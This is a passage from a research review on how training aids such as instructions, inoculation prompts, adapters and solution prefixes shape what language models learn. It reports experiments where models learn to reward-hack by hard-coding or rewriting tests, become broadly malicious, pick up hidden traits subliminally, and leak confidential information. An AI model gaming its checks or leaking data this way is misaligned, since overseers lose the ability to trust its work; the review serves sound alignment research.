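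This is some of the most direct support for the internalization argument because it compares internal states as well as outputs. The internal change that an instruction caused reappears in a model trained without the instruction. But the result applies only to instructions whose effect is close to a single vector, and a love of cats is much simpler than an approach to programming problems.

The trait can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen's default system prompt while training a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model instructed to love wolves. In their strongest run with that prompt, the trained model named wolves 50.4% of the time under the same prompt, but only 12.9% under an empty one. The baseline was 8.9%. So the student learned the preference without being given the teacher's instruction, but showed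 it much more strongly when the unrelated default prompt was present. Azarbal's team trained and tested their model under the same neutral conditions, so their test could not distinguish a general tendency from one that depended on those conditions.

Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw it disappear when they trained all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it with full fine-tuning in a small model, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's hard to say how much of this applies to GPT-4o-mini.

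Azarbal's team used the other OpenAI models to separate the two channels. They reasoned that subliminal signals work only between copies of the same model, so an effect that appears in a different model must come from something any model could pick up, such as talk about tests. Every model hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it, so they concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the answers, so subliminal signals may have contributed there.

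Later work has weakened the assumption behind this test. Tang and colleagues found subliminal transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though it was usually much weaker than between matching models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control, with a median gain among them of 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on numbers from a copy of itself that preferred cats named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same numbers named cats in a few percent of its answers.

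Abilities may transfer between different models even less readily than preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was very good at counting letters answered ordinary, unrelated instructions. Training another copy of the same model on those answers improved its letter counting by 16.8 percentage points. A Nemotron model trained on the teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

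A rise in hacking in GPT-4o therefore doesn't by itself rule out subliminal learning, especially as models from one company may be more alike than Qwen and Llama are. But transfer between different models is usually small, and half of the training answers openly discussed tests, so the readable reasoning probably caused most of the rise.

### The same words or the same computation

Even if the reasoning text was responsible, that would not establish Turner's second premise, that training strengthens the computation that produced the rewarded words. Rewarding a rollout does make its words more likely, as the mathematics shows. But the gradient points toward whatever weight change most easily does this, which could strengthen a different computation with the same output.

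The difference matters most when the developer removes the aid before the update. During sampling, the model wrote "I need to make sure the tests pass" partly because it was processing an instruction to pass them. That instruction is no longer in the input during the update, so training can't strengthen the link between the instruction and the sentence. Training has to make the sentence likely in some other way, for example by strengthening a general interest in tests.

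In Azarbal's experiment, Turner's premise applies most literally to the model trained with the instruction, because its updates acted on the same computations that had produced the answers. But that model hacked less. The increase in hacking came from training without the instruction, where the model learned to imitate reasoning it would seldom have produced in that context. This is more like training on demonstrations than reinforcing the model's own habits. The result still supports internalization as an outcome, because the model showed the elicited tendency without the aid, but it is weaker support for the explanation that reward reinforces computations.

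The steering-vector results narrow this gap. Training without the instruction recreated much of the internal shift that the instruction had caused, so "some other route" can end up close to the original one. Nobody has shown this for a long chain of reasoning about code.

The filter, which keeps only honest answers, might also explain the rise in hacking. Some problems are hard to hack, so the filter could fill the data with cases in which the model talks about the tests and then has no good way to cheat. Sampling ten answers per problem limits this effect. If the model hacks a problem 70% of the time, there is still a 97% chance of at least one honest answer in ten attempts, and at 90% the chance is 65%. But the filter can also select among answers to the same problem. Where hacking is tempting, the honest answers may be those in which the model noticed the faulty test, considered writing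 a special case for it and decided against it. A control could sample answers without the instruction, filter them in the same way and train on those. If hacking rose there too, the filter would be responsible rather than the instruction.

The experiment also trained the model to imitate only successful attempts, so failed attempts could not discourage the fixation on tests. In reinforcement learning, the case for internalization is strongest when the elicited reasoning helps earn the reward.

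### Training on answers without the reasoning

The most informative follow-up would be to delete the reasoning and train on the honest code alone. If the model still hacked more, the tendency would have to be passing through the code. The original study didn't include this run, but it did include a related guess that choosing answers so that half as many mentioned the tests would shrink the effect by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. This guess evidently reflects an expectation that part of the effect in GPT-4o-mini comes from something other than open talk about tests.

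A later experiment comes close to an answer-only test. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an AI agent at work. The records contained only tool calls and their results, with no reasoning. Some of the steps were harmful, such as slowing another program to free up computing power. Dixit had Gemini delete the harmful steps, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on what was left, and tested it in a scenario where it could leak confidential information.

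| Training data | Leaking |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records, harmful steps deleted | 24.6% |
| Records written as harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

Deleting the harmful steps made almost no difference, so a tendency can apparently transfer even when bad actions are filtered out and reasoning is absent. It also transferred from a Gemini model to a Llama model. Training on the filtered records rather than the ones that were harmless from the start accounted for 9.1 points, a little under half of the total rise. This comparison matters most because neither set contained harmful steps. The rest of the rise came from training on Gemini's records of either kind.

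Dixit doesn't know whether the signal lies in the wording of the tool calls or in their order. Deleting steps can also leave an odd sequence, whereas Azarbal's team kept complete honest answers. The leaking rates come from a single scenario run 1,000 times, so another scenario might give different results. Other tests for scheming found none in any of the models.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) directly compared keeping the reasoning with deleting it, but with bad answers instead of good ones. Training on the answers with their reasoning left the model less misaligned under certain prompts than training on the answers alone. The paper's hypothesis was that reasoning might help by giving a harmless explanation for a bad answer, for instance that the user had asked for something incorrect. Azarbal's data instead paired suspect reasoning with good code. If the explanations are right in both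 cases, what a model learns from an answer depends partly on the reasoning that comes with it, and deleting the reasoning from Azarbal's data should reduce the hacking. Dixit's results suggest that some hacking might remain.

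## The view that the behavior stays tied to the aid

In Azarbal's experiment, hacking fell when the training examples kept the instruction to pass the tests. On the conditional view, this is expected because an instruction such as "pass the tests at any cost" already makes the model focus on the tests in its reasoning. Training can therefore fit that reasoning without making the model more fixated on tests in general, and the model learns something like "do this when asked".

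Most of the evidence comes from inoculation prompting. Unlike an inoculation prompt, an exploration aid is meant to elicit wanted behavior. But a developer who keeps the aid in the prompt during the update is training the model in the same way, so the results are relevant to exploration aids too.

### How much is left to learn

Wichers and colleagues turned the argument into a formula. Let r be the rate of some behavior in the training answers, and p the rate at which the model shows it before training when it has the prompt. If training continues until the model matches its data, the rate with the prompt changes by r − p. The rate without the prompt changes by

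k · (r − p)

where k is the share of the change that remains without the prompt, as before. Suppose every training answer special-cases the tests. A prompt that already makes the model do this 30% of the time leaves 70 percentage points to learn, and a prompt that makes it do so 90% of the time leaves 10. With k = 1, hacking without the prompt rises by 70 points in one case and 10 in the other.

The product can be small for two reasons. If p is close to r, the model has almost nothing to learn, because it would already have hacked on request before training. If k is close to 0, the model may learn a great deal but show it only when the prompt is there, which Riché and Warncke call conditionalization. A high p protects only against behaviors that the prompt brings out, while a low k keeps everything the model learns, including the skills the developer wanted, from appearing without the prompt.

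Exploration aids are meant to raise p for the wanted behavior, but by the formula, a higher p leaves less to learn. In the running example, the instruction raises the rate of honest solutions to 25%, which leaves up to 75 points to learn. A hint that raises it to 95% leaves only 5. Wichers and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they trained on pairs of traits. When the training answers were playful and brief, a model prompted for brevity learned most of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness kept the model from learning either trait, because playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway.

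### Learning one trait from data that shows two

Tan and colleagues published a paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, in the same month, October 2025. The two groups had been testing the same idea separately, and Daniel Tan suggested the name.

In the simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to grade-school math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on these answers, also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never spoke Spanish in later conversations but still often wrote in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model rarely wrote in capitals but still often spoke Spanish.

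The separation wasn't perfect. In GPT-4.1, the prompt about Spanish also reduced the capitalization. When the team repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the result depended on the test prompt. The model answered in capitalized English 35% of the time under "You are a helpful assistant", and 75% of the time when that prompt also asked it to be concise.

A more serious application is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behavior makes a model malicious more broadly. For example, a model trained to write code with security holes may express hostility toward humans in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues produced this effect with three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, adding a general description of malice, "You are a malicious, evil assistant," to the training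 prompts greatly reduced the broad misalignment. The models still showed the narrow behavior when tested without the prompt, including writing insecure code.

Two further experiments suggest that a prompt's effect depends on what the model expects after reading it. In one, the team compared two similarly worded prompts. The first said that the model's code often has a subtle error, and the second didn't mention an error. Only the first reduced misalignment.

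In the other experiment, they first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the lesson about Alice, the same training made the model speak German as Bob too. The name Alice, meaningless on its own, worked as an inoculation prompt because the model had already learned to associate it with German. A variant in which Alice wrote in capitals worked less well.

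The meaning of the prompt doesn't account for everything, though. Tan and colleagues also tried inoculation against subliminal learning. Without inoculation, the rate at which GPT-4.1 named owls as its favorite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. A prompt saying that the model hates owls prevented the increase, while one saying that it loves birds did not, so the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude the prompt expressed.

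### Do stronger prompts protect better?

Wichers and colleagues used data that a careless developer might collect. In one setting, they fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B only on hacks, which were programming answers that returned the test's expected output as a fixed value. The training prompt asked for code that would work only on the given test. The resulting model wrote more correct solutions and fewer hacks than one trained without that request. With two of the four prompts they tried, it even outperformed the original model, probably because it had learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacks. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, helped much less.

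If p is what matters, prompts that bring out more of the behavior before training should suppress more of it afterwards. To check this, Wichers and colleagues compared many prompts in each setting:

| Unwanted behavior | Training data | Model | Correlation between eliciting and suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the test | Python problems with hard-coded answers | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
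| Agreeing with wrong answers | Math conversations in which the user is always right | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Judging restaurant reviews by whether they mention ambiance | Reviews in which ambiance always goes with a high score | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Harassment | Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Qwen-2-7B | 0.69 |

The correlations support the argument but leave a lot unexplained. They include neutral and unrelated prompts, which neither elicit nor suppress the behavior much, so part of each correlation comes from the contrast between relevant and irrelevant prompts. Among relevant prompts, small changes in wording could have large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

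The programming results for Qwen-2-7B fit the formula worst. None of the prompts made the untrained model hack, so p was zero and the formula predicts no protection, but the prompts worked anyway. Similarly, showing Mixtral an example of a hack didn't make it hack, but the example worked as an inoculation prompt. In these cases k must have been low for hacking in particular. The models apparently learned during training to connect the hacks with prompts that described them, even though they hadn't acted on those prompts before.

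### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

Both studies fine-tuned models on fixed answers, while Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried inoculation in reinforcement learning in *Countdown-Code*. The model gets a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, and has to combine them with basic arithmetic to reach a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. The model can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, but also by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers can check the arithmetic themselves, so they know exactly how often a model cheats.

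Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Results changed when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the approximately 1.2% that passed by cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, cheating by Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose from almost zero to a peak of 80–90%, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat, and some smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time.

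Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the smaller models had simply seen too few cheating examples by fixing the training set at 2,000 solutions and varying the share that cheated. More cheating examples made hacking start earlier. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at a hacking rate of about 19% when 5% of the training set was cheating examples, and reached roughly 50% when the share was 10% or 20%.

The demonstrations also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. The cheating then spread to ordinary programming problems. On the HumanEval benchmark, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% before any training to 38% afterwards. The model usually hard-coded the answers to the visible tests there, so it had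 learned more than one particular exploit.

For inoculation, Khalifa and colleagues added a few sentences to the training prompt explaining that the model could override the test. With these sentences, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on nearly every problem. Without them, cheating almost disappeared. This is the clearest result for the conditional view in reinforcement learning, especially because the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without the added sentences had produced models that cheated unasked. But the comparison covers only the exact training prompt and the prompt without the added sentences. The researchers did not report how the inoculated models behaved under similar prompts or on HumanEval.

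With inoculation, the rate of honest solutions also dropped early in training and only partly recovered. GRPO may explain some of this, because groups in which nearly every rollout earns full reward by cheating give the model little practice at the puzzle. Removing the cheating demonstrations before fine-tuning led to the highest rate of honest solutions of any condition, about 78%.

A second environment gave weaker results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces a programming task in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the function that runs the tests. The prompt names the function but doesn't point out the loophole. In the first experiments with this task, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its attempts before training. It found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end of training it hacked 79% of the time.

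Inoculation prompts protected Qwen3-4B only modestly. Their effect varied widely between training runs, and the model lost some programming ability. A penalty based on perfect detection of hacks kept hacking at about zero, and the model became better at programming than one trained without any loophole. The difference from *Countdown-Code* may arise because Khalifa's models had already seen the hack in demonstrations and had a prompt that contained exact instructions for it, while Qwen3-4B had to discover its hack during training.

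### Why a general prompt may be enough in reinforcement learning

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who co-wrote the fine-tuning study by Wichers and colleagues, found it puzzling that the prompts that worked best in that study described the misbehavior quite exactly, while Anthropic had found that general prompts worked well in reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a reduction of 75–90% in emergent misalignment from Anthropic's production training.

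Mallen's explanation depends on where the training answers come from. If a well-behaved model hacks when given a prompt that permits hacking, the prompt is probably the reason. An easy way for training to make that answer more likely is to increase the prompt's influence, which has no effect once the prompt is removed. In the toy model, this learning goes into b. This applies even to a vague prompt, because the model itself produced the hack in response to it.

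In off-policy training, the answers weren't generated from the training prompt and may not fit it. Mallen gives the example of pairing the prompt "please hack the test cases" with a transcript in which the AI insults the user. The prompt doesn't make insults more likely, so training has no existing connection between the two to strengthen and may make the model more insulting in general. Only a prompt that describes the insults would prevent this. Mallen saw the same risk in recontextualization, because any hacks sampled under a prompt that asks for good behavior happened without permission.

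Someone replied by asking how the prompt that produced an answer could affect the update, since the update uses only the answer and the training prompt. Mallen agreed, and said the claim was about how well the answer fits the training prompt. A model with permission to hack may tend toward one kind of hack, and a model without it toward another. Training on the first kind under the permissive prompt can strengthen an existing link between that prompt and the hack, but training on the other kind can't, so the change is more likely to spread beyond the prompt.

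Another reply added that the sampling prompt affects the reasoning in the answer. A model that hacks after being told not to may write something like "I know I'm not supposed to do this, but I'll do it anyway". Training on that reasoning could teach something worse than hacking on request, even if the training prompt gives permission.

Mallen offered the account as a hypothesis and suggested an experiment in which developers sample without the permissive prompt but discard any answer that would be improbable with it. If Mallen is right, this would avoid encouraging hacks during sampling and still keep what the model learns tied to the prompt.

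In off-policy fine-tuning, the general prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" kept the model from learning general malice, but the model still learned to write insecure code. Mallen's account would predict this result, though the prompt's partial success may look like a counterexample at first.

For exploration aids, the argument implies both a benefit and a drawback. If a developer samples with "pass the tests at any cost" and keeps that instruction for the update, the fixation on tests should be tied to the instruction. But the instruction also made the honest solutions possible, and the same reasoning suggests that training will strengthen the link from the instruction to honest code. The skill might then disappear along with the fixation when the instruction is removed.

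### Prompts that have nothing to do with the behavior

Riché and Warncke (February 2026) asked how much of the effect of inoculation is due to conditionalization. They tried training prompts unrelated to the traits in the data, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". Such a prompt doesn't elicit the behavior, so it doesn't change p. If training with it still keeps a trait from appearing later, the cause must be a low k.

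They repeated and extended seven set-ups from the two 2025 papers, mostly with small Qwen models. When they trained a model on answers with a pair of traits, such as French and playfulness, irrelevant prompts partly or completely suppressed some of the traits. Irrelevant prompts also had a moderate effect on emergent misalignment. Misalignment fell even when they trained the model with Qwen's default system prompt and tested it with "You are a helpful assistant", a change that would not normally be called inoculation. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, however, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more.

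In most of the set-ups, real inoculation prompts reduced both the trait the researchers wanted to remove and the one they wanted to keep. A low k predicts this, but a high p does not unless the prompt happens to elicit both traits. Riché and Warncke point out that some prompts do. If a prompt asks for everything the training answers contain, the model matches its data from the start and hardly learns. A test would then show less of the unwanted trait because the prompt had prevented most of the learning rather than directed it.

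To counter this, they replaced the fixed prompt with thousands of paraphrases that still ask for the unwanted trait, so the model can no longer rely on one exact wording. This worked well for two pairs of traits, where the wanted trait returned and the unwanted one stayed low. In most other set-ups the unwanted trait came back too, and with insecure code the protection disappeared completely. Much of the original protection therefore seems to have depended on the fixed wording. The test isn't conclusive, however, because varied wording may also make it harder for the model to learn the connection that inoculation relies on.

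Riché and Warncke don't conclude that inoculation is only conditionalization. When it works well, it suppresses the unwanted trait much more than the wanted one, which an arbitrary cue couldn't do. They suspect that the model quickly learns to connect the prompt with the trait it describes, and that training then pushes it less to learn that trait in general. This would also explain why the prompts worked on Qwen-2-7B without making it hack first.

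The size of k still varies widely between studies. Wichers and colleagues found it close to 1 after training on about 1,700 examples. Riché and Warncke used about 10,000 in a similar set-up and found that the suppression from irrelevant prompts grew with the amount of data. Perhaps a model needs many examples before it treats a prompt as a cue, although their experiment with Spanish and capitals showed no such trend.

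Results with meaningless strings conflict as well. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string in the prompt didn't prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code. But a reply to Mallen described an experiment by Alex Cloud in which a random string worked about as well as an inoculation prompt. With the prompt present, Cloud's model was more misaligned than a model trained on the same data without a prompt. It had apparently developed a normal mode and a malicious one, and the prompt switched between them. Another participant guessed that genuine inoculation and this kind of switch each account for about half of the effect with insecure code.

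### When the behavior comes back

Inoculated behaviors do return under some other prompts. Tan and colleagues tested a model trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. It gave almost no misaligned answers under ordinary prompts. Unsurprisingly, "You are evil" brought the misalignment back, but so did "You write secure code", which describes the opposite of what the training data showed.

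They found something similar in models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. The prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" made these models give misaligned answers a small fraction of the time. The original model gave none under the same prompt, so the trained models weren't simply following an instruction.

Riché and colleagues tested such triggers more systematically, with 48 questions and 40 answers to each. Inoculated models became misaligned under prompts that negated the original ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant") and under prompts that only copied its sentence structure ("You are a surprising, mysterious assistant"). Harmless remarks containing the word "evil" also triggered misalignment, as did prompts that mentioned the topic of the training data. In the toy model, these prompts correspond to contexts between no aid and the full aid.

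Longer training may cause the unwanted behavior to appear even under ordinary prompts. In preliminary experiments on reward hacking and toxic replies, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation became less effective with more training steps. They suspect that training gradually changes how the model understands the prompt. They also found that two of their six models followed requests for the unwanted behavior more readily than models trained without inoculation. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, also complied more often with harmful requests in general.

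### Inoculation without words

Inoculation adapters, which Riché and colleagues introduced in June 2026, change the model itself instead of using a prompt. They first train a LoRA adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. Then they attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the frozen adapter already makes the model show the trait, training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. They remove the first adapter before the model is used. Preventative steering works the same way, but with a steering vector in place of the first adapter.

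The method gives the model no information about its situation, so its success suggests that inoculation only needs the trait to be already present, not a verbal excuse for the behavior. The method also works for behaviors that no prompt can elicit. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on French answers written in a cipher it didn't know, wanting it to learn French but not the cipher. An inoculation prompt couldn't make the model use the cipher, and it didn't stop the model from learning it. With an adapter that had already learned the cipher, the model learned some French without reliably learning to encode it.

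Two control experiments tested whether any frozen adapter would suppress the unwanted trait. An adapter with random weights made no difference. One trained on an unrelated trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait somewhat, but suppressed the unwanted one much less than the proper adapter did. A little conditionalization therefore seems to occur here too, but most of the suppression depends on training the adapter on the right trait.

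The basic version of the method produced no new triggers in the three set-ups where inoculation prompts had produced many. Riché and colleagues also had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each model to look for prompts that bring out harmful behavior. The prompts it found did not make the adapter-trained models significantly more misaligned than the model had been before fine-tuning. This is likely because nothing a user types can resemble the missing adapter the way it can resemble another prompt.

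Averaged over nine set-ups, the basic adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but preserved less of the wanted one than inoculation prompts did, though the margins of error were wide. Two refined versions, which let the model learn when to weaken the frozen adapter, preserved more of the wanted trait. However, they suppressed the unwanted one less, and some of the unexpected triggers returned.

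## The view that the reward shapes the behavior and the aid drops out

The internalization and conditional behavior views both explain what a model learns by the behavior the aid elicited. The third view explains it by the behavior that earned reward. In the running example, only honest code earned reward, so the model should end up writing honest code. The line "pass the tests at any cost" should matter only because it helped the model find honest code to begin with.

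This view has the most mathematics behind it. The oldest result predates language models and concerns an aid that changes the reward itself.

### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping adds extra rewards during training to guide a learner toward a distant goal, but these rewards can produce unintended behavior. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point and kept collecting the reward.

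The slides present a result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who found a kind of extra reward that can't cause this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how close s is to the goal. Then, for each step from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A step to a higher potential earns a bonus, and a step back costs about as much.

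The proof takes one line of algebra. A policy's total counts the reward at step t with weight γ^t, so the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does every later term. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the learner starts and not on what it does. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. For tasks that never end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that the potential be bounded.

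In a small example from Klassen's slides, each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step forward makes the reward +2 for a step forward and −1 for a step back. An agent that goes back and forth gains 1 per round trip, so it does better by never reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, a step back has a reward of −4. The round trip then totals −2, the same as without a bonus.

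Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward of another form can change the best policy, unless more is known about the task.

The potential still affects learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potentials added to its estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the choice of potential can change the speed of learning, though it doesn't change the best policy.

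A hint or prefill usually changes the model's input but not its reward, so the shaping theorem doesn't cover it. A newer theorem covers prefills.

### Starting from the middle of a solution

PrefixRL is the method of Setlur and colleagues, who start the model partway through a correct solution. Their main experiments worked as follows:

1. They chose 1,000 mathematics problems that a Llama-3.1-8B model, already trained to reason at length, had failed 512 times out of 512.
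2. They let the model keep trying until it had solved each problem once.
3. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, which gave 3,000 prefixed problems.
4. They ran reinforcement learning on the 3,000 prefixed problems together with the 1,000 originals. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and the updates skipped the words of the prefix.

The prefixes help because they get the model past the step it can't find on its own. On five problems the researchers examined closely, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, then jumped.

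Training maximizes the sum of two quantities:

(expected number of prefixes completed correctly) + (expected number of original problems solved)

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes only the number of original problems solved. Setlur and colleagues proved that adding the prefixed problems doesn't conflict with this goal, because any policy with the highest possible sum across both kinds of problem also solves as many original problems as any policy can.

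The argument depends on each prefix coming from a correct solution and on the model being able to become a policy that writes exactly those solutions every time. Such a policy would complete all 3,000 prefixes and solve all 1,000 original problems, for a sum of 4,000. No policy can score higher, so any policy with the highest sum must also score 4,000, which requires solving every original problem.

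If either assumption is false, the conclusion can be wrong. Training on a prefix that contains a serious mistake might reward a habit that hurts performance on the original problem. If the model were too small to do well both with and without prefixes, it might get the highest total reward by failing some of the original problems.

The mixture also has to include the original problems. With only the prefixed problems, a model could reach the maximum of 3,000 even if it wrote nonsense whenever the prefix was missing. So the theorem gives no reason to expect that practice with an aid will improve performance without it.

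Another theorem bounds how quickly the model learns. After T updates, the model's shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of √(D/T), plus an error from estimating values with a limited number of samples. D measures how far the starting model is from one that writes the stored solutions. If finding each solution took at most R attempts, D grows only with the logarithm of R, so going from 100 attempts to 10,000 doubles it.

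Setlur and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a task in which the learner must guess a hidden string of zeros and ones. A random guess at 30 digits is right about once in a billion attempts, but a learner given the first 29 digits guesses the last one correctly half the time. It can learn the last digit, then the one before it, and so on back to the first.

The proof about speed applies to an idealized algorithm that draws new prefixes at every step, while the real runs reused the same three prefixes for each problem. Qu and colleagues, who use a similar method, warn that training language models may break several assumptions behind such theorems, including the assumption that the model can reproduce the solutions.

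### Back-generalization

The theorem does not cover training on prefixed problems alone. Setlur and colleagues found back-generalization, the improvement on unprefixed problems, in that setting.

When the training prefixes included fairly short ones, accuracy rose first for prefixes of about the trained length, then for shorter ones, and finally for problems without a prefix. When all the training prefixes were very long, accuracy on problems without a prefix took much longer to improve, but the gain was measurable after 800 training steps. The gain was weaker when the prefixes came from another model. Llama models trained on mostly long prefixes written by Qwen3-4B had improved little on problems without a prefix after 800 steps.

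This result counts against a strict conditional view but, like any improvement on the unaided task, doesn't separate internalization from the effect of reward.

To separate them, Setlur and colleagues trained a model on prefixes of a single solution and counted how often its answers named particular theorems. More than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result about which patterns of connections a network can have. At first, the model used this theorem in about 90% of its answers to the prefixed problem. It used the theorem less and less as training went on, though the prefixes mentioned it just as often. Over the same period, it began to use Dirichlet's theorem more, which had appeared in under 2% of its answers at the start. Both changes also occurred when the model worked on the problem without a prefix.

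This is the best evidence for the third view. The aid kept pointing to one method while the reward favored another, and without the aid, the model used the method the reward favored. However, the experiment covered only one problem, and counting keywords is a rough way to measure which method a model uses. The reward could also promote Dirichlet's theorem only because the model sometimes tried it, so an aid strong enough to eliminate every alternative would have prevented this result. At a rate of 2%, about 15% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one such attempt, which is enough for training to reinforce it.

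Another experiment used a related problem as the aid. Researchers trained a model on a problem asking how many games are needed for all 30 teams in a league to play equally often. The prompt also included a fully solved problem about adding friendships among 300 people until everyone has the same number of friends. Both problems amount to linking points so that each has the same number of links. After training, the model's chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts was 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem, which it had seen only in the prompt. Standard training on the league problem alone raised the chance to 18% on that problem and helped little with the other. Putting an unrelated problem in the prompt instead, about projecting a sphere onto a plane, gave no such benefit.

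The model hadn't memorized the friendship solution. Training barely raised the probability it assigned to that text, and it tended to reach the answer by a different route. But the prompt contained a full solution, presumably including the final number, 151, so the model could still have learned to associate the problem with that number by repeating it in rewarded rollouts. The 63% on the league problem is safer evidence because the prompt didn't contain that problem's solution.

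With the full version of PrefixRL, which includes the original problems in the training mixture, Llama's single-attempt success rate on AIME 2025, a US high-school math competition, rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. On HMMT 2025, a harder competition, it rose from 29.2% to 49.4%. The problems from these competitions weren't in the training set, so the model had learned more than a set of answers.

The competition results are weaker evidence of back-generalization, since the model also practiced without prefixes. The same problem affects *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026), which shortens the prefixes to nothing by the end of training. With this method, a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached more than twice the accuracy of plain GRPO on new problems. Beliaev sees a sign of back-generalization in the model's unaided success on problems it could almost never solve at first. But once the prefixes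 have made some unaided successes possible, ordinary reinforcement learning can make them more frequent.

### When easy problems crowd out hard ones

Adding problems that the model can already solve can do a lot of damage. If reward alone shaped the behavior, adding them should be harmless, since solving them doesn't stop the model from solving others.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues described the cause in *Ray Interference* (2019), before reinforcement learning on language models was common. A reinforcement learner produces its own training data, so whatever it already does well generates most of the learning signal. When its skills share the same parameters, it can end up learning them one at a time, with long plateaus in between, even if learning them in parallel would be faster.

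The toy model explains the imbalance, because its expected update for a behavior with success rate p is p(1 − p). Qu and colleagues mixed hard problems, which their model solved 0.57% of the time, with easy ones, which it solved about 30% of the time. The expected updates are about 0.006 and 0.21, so an easy problem's expected update to the shared weights is about 37 times as large as a hard one's.

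An experiment with just two training problems, one easy and one hard, isolated the effect. When the easy problem was unrelated to the hard one, the model learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on the hard one alone. An easy problem on a similar topic slowed learning less.

Their remedy is POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration). For each hard problem, they find the shortest opening of a human-written solution that lets the model succeed at least once. They put that opening in the prompt and tell the model to study it and continue from where it stops. Training mixes guided and unguided versions of the same hard problems in a 1:1 ratio. As in PrefixRL, the model never trains on the words of the written solution.

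The table shows the share of problems Qwen3-4B solved on a single attempt after training on different mixtures. The hard problems are the 256 it trained on.

| Training mixture | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with guidance | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
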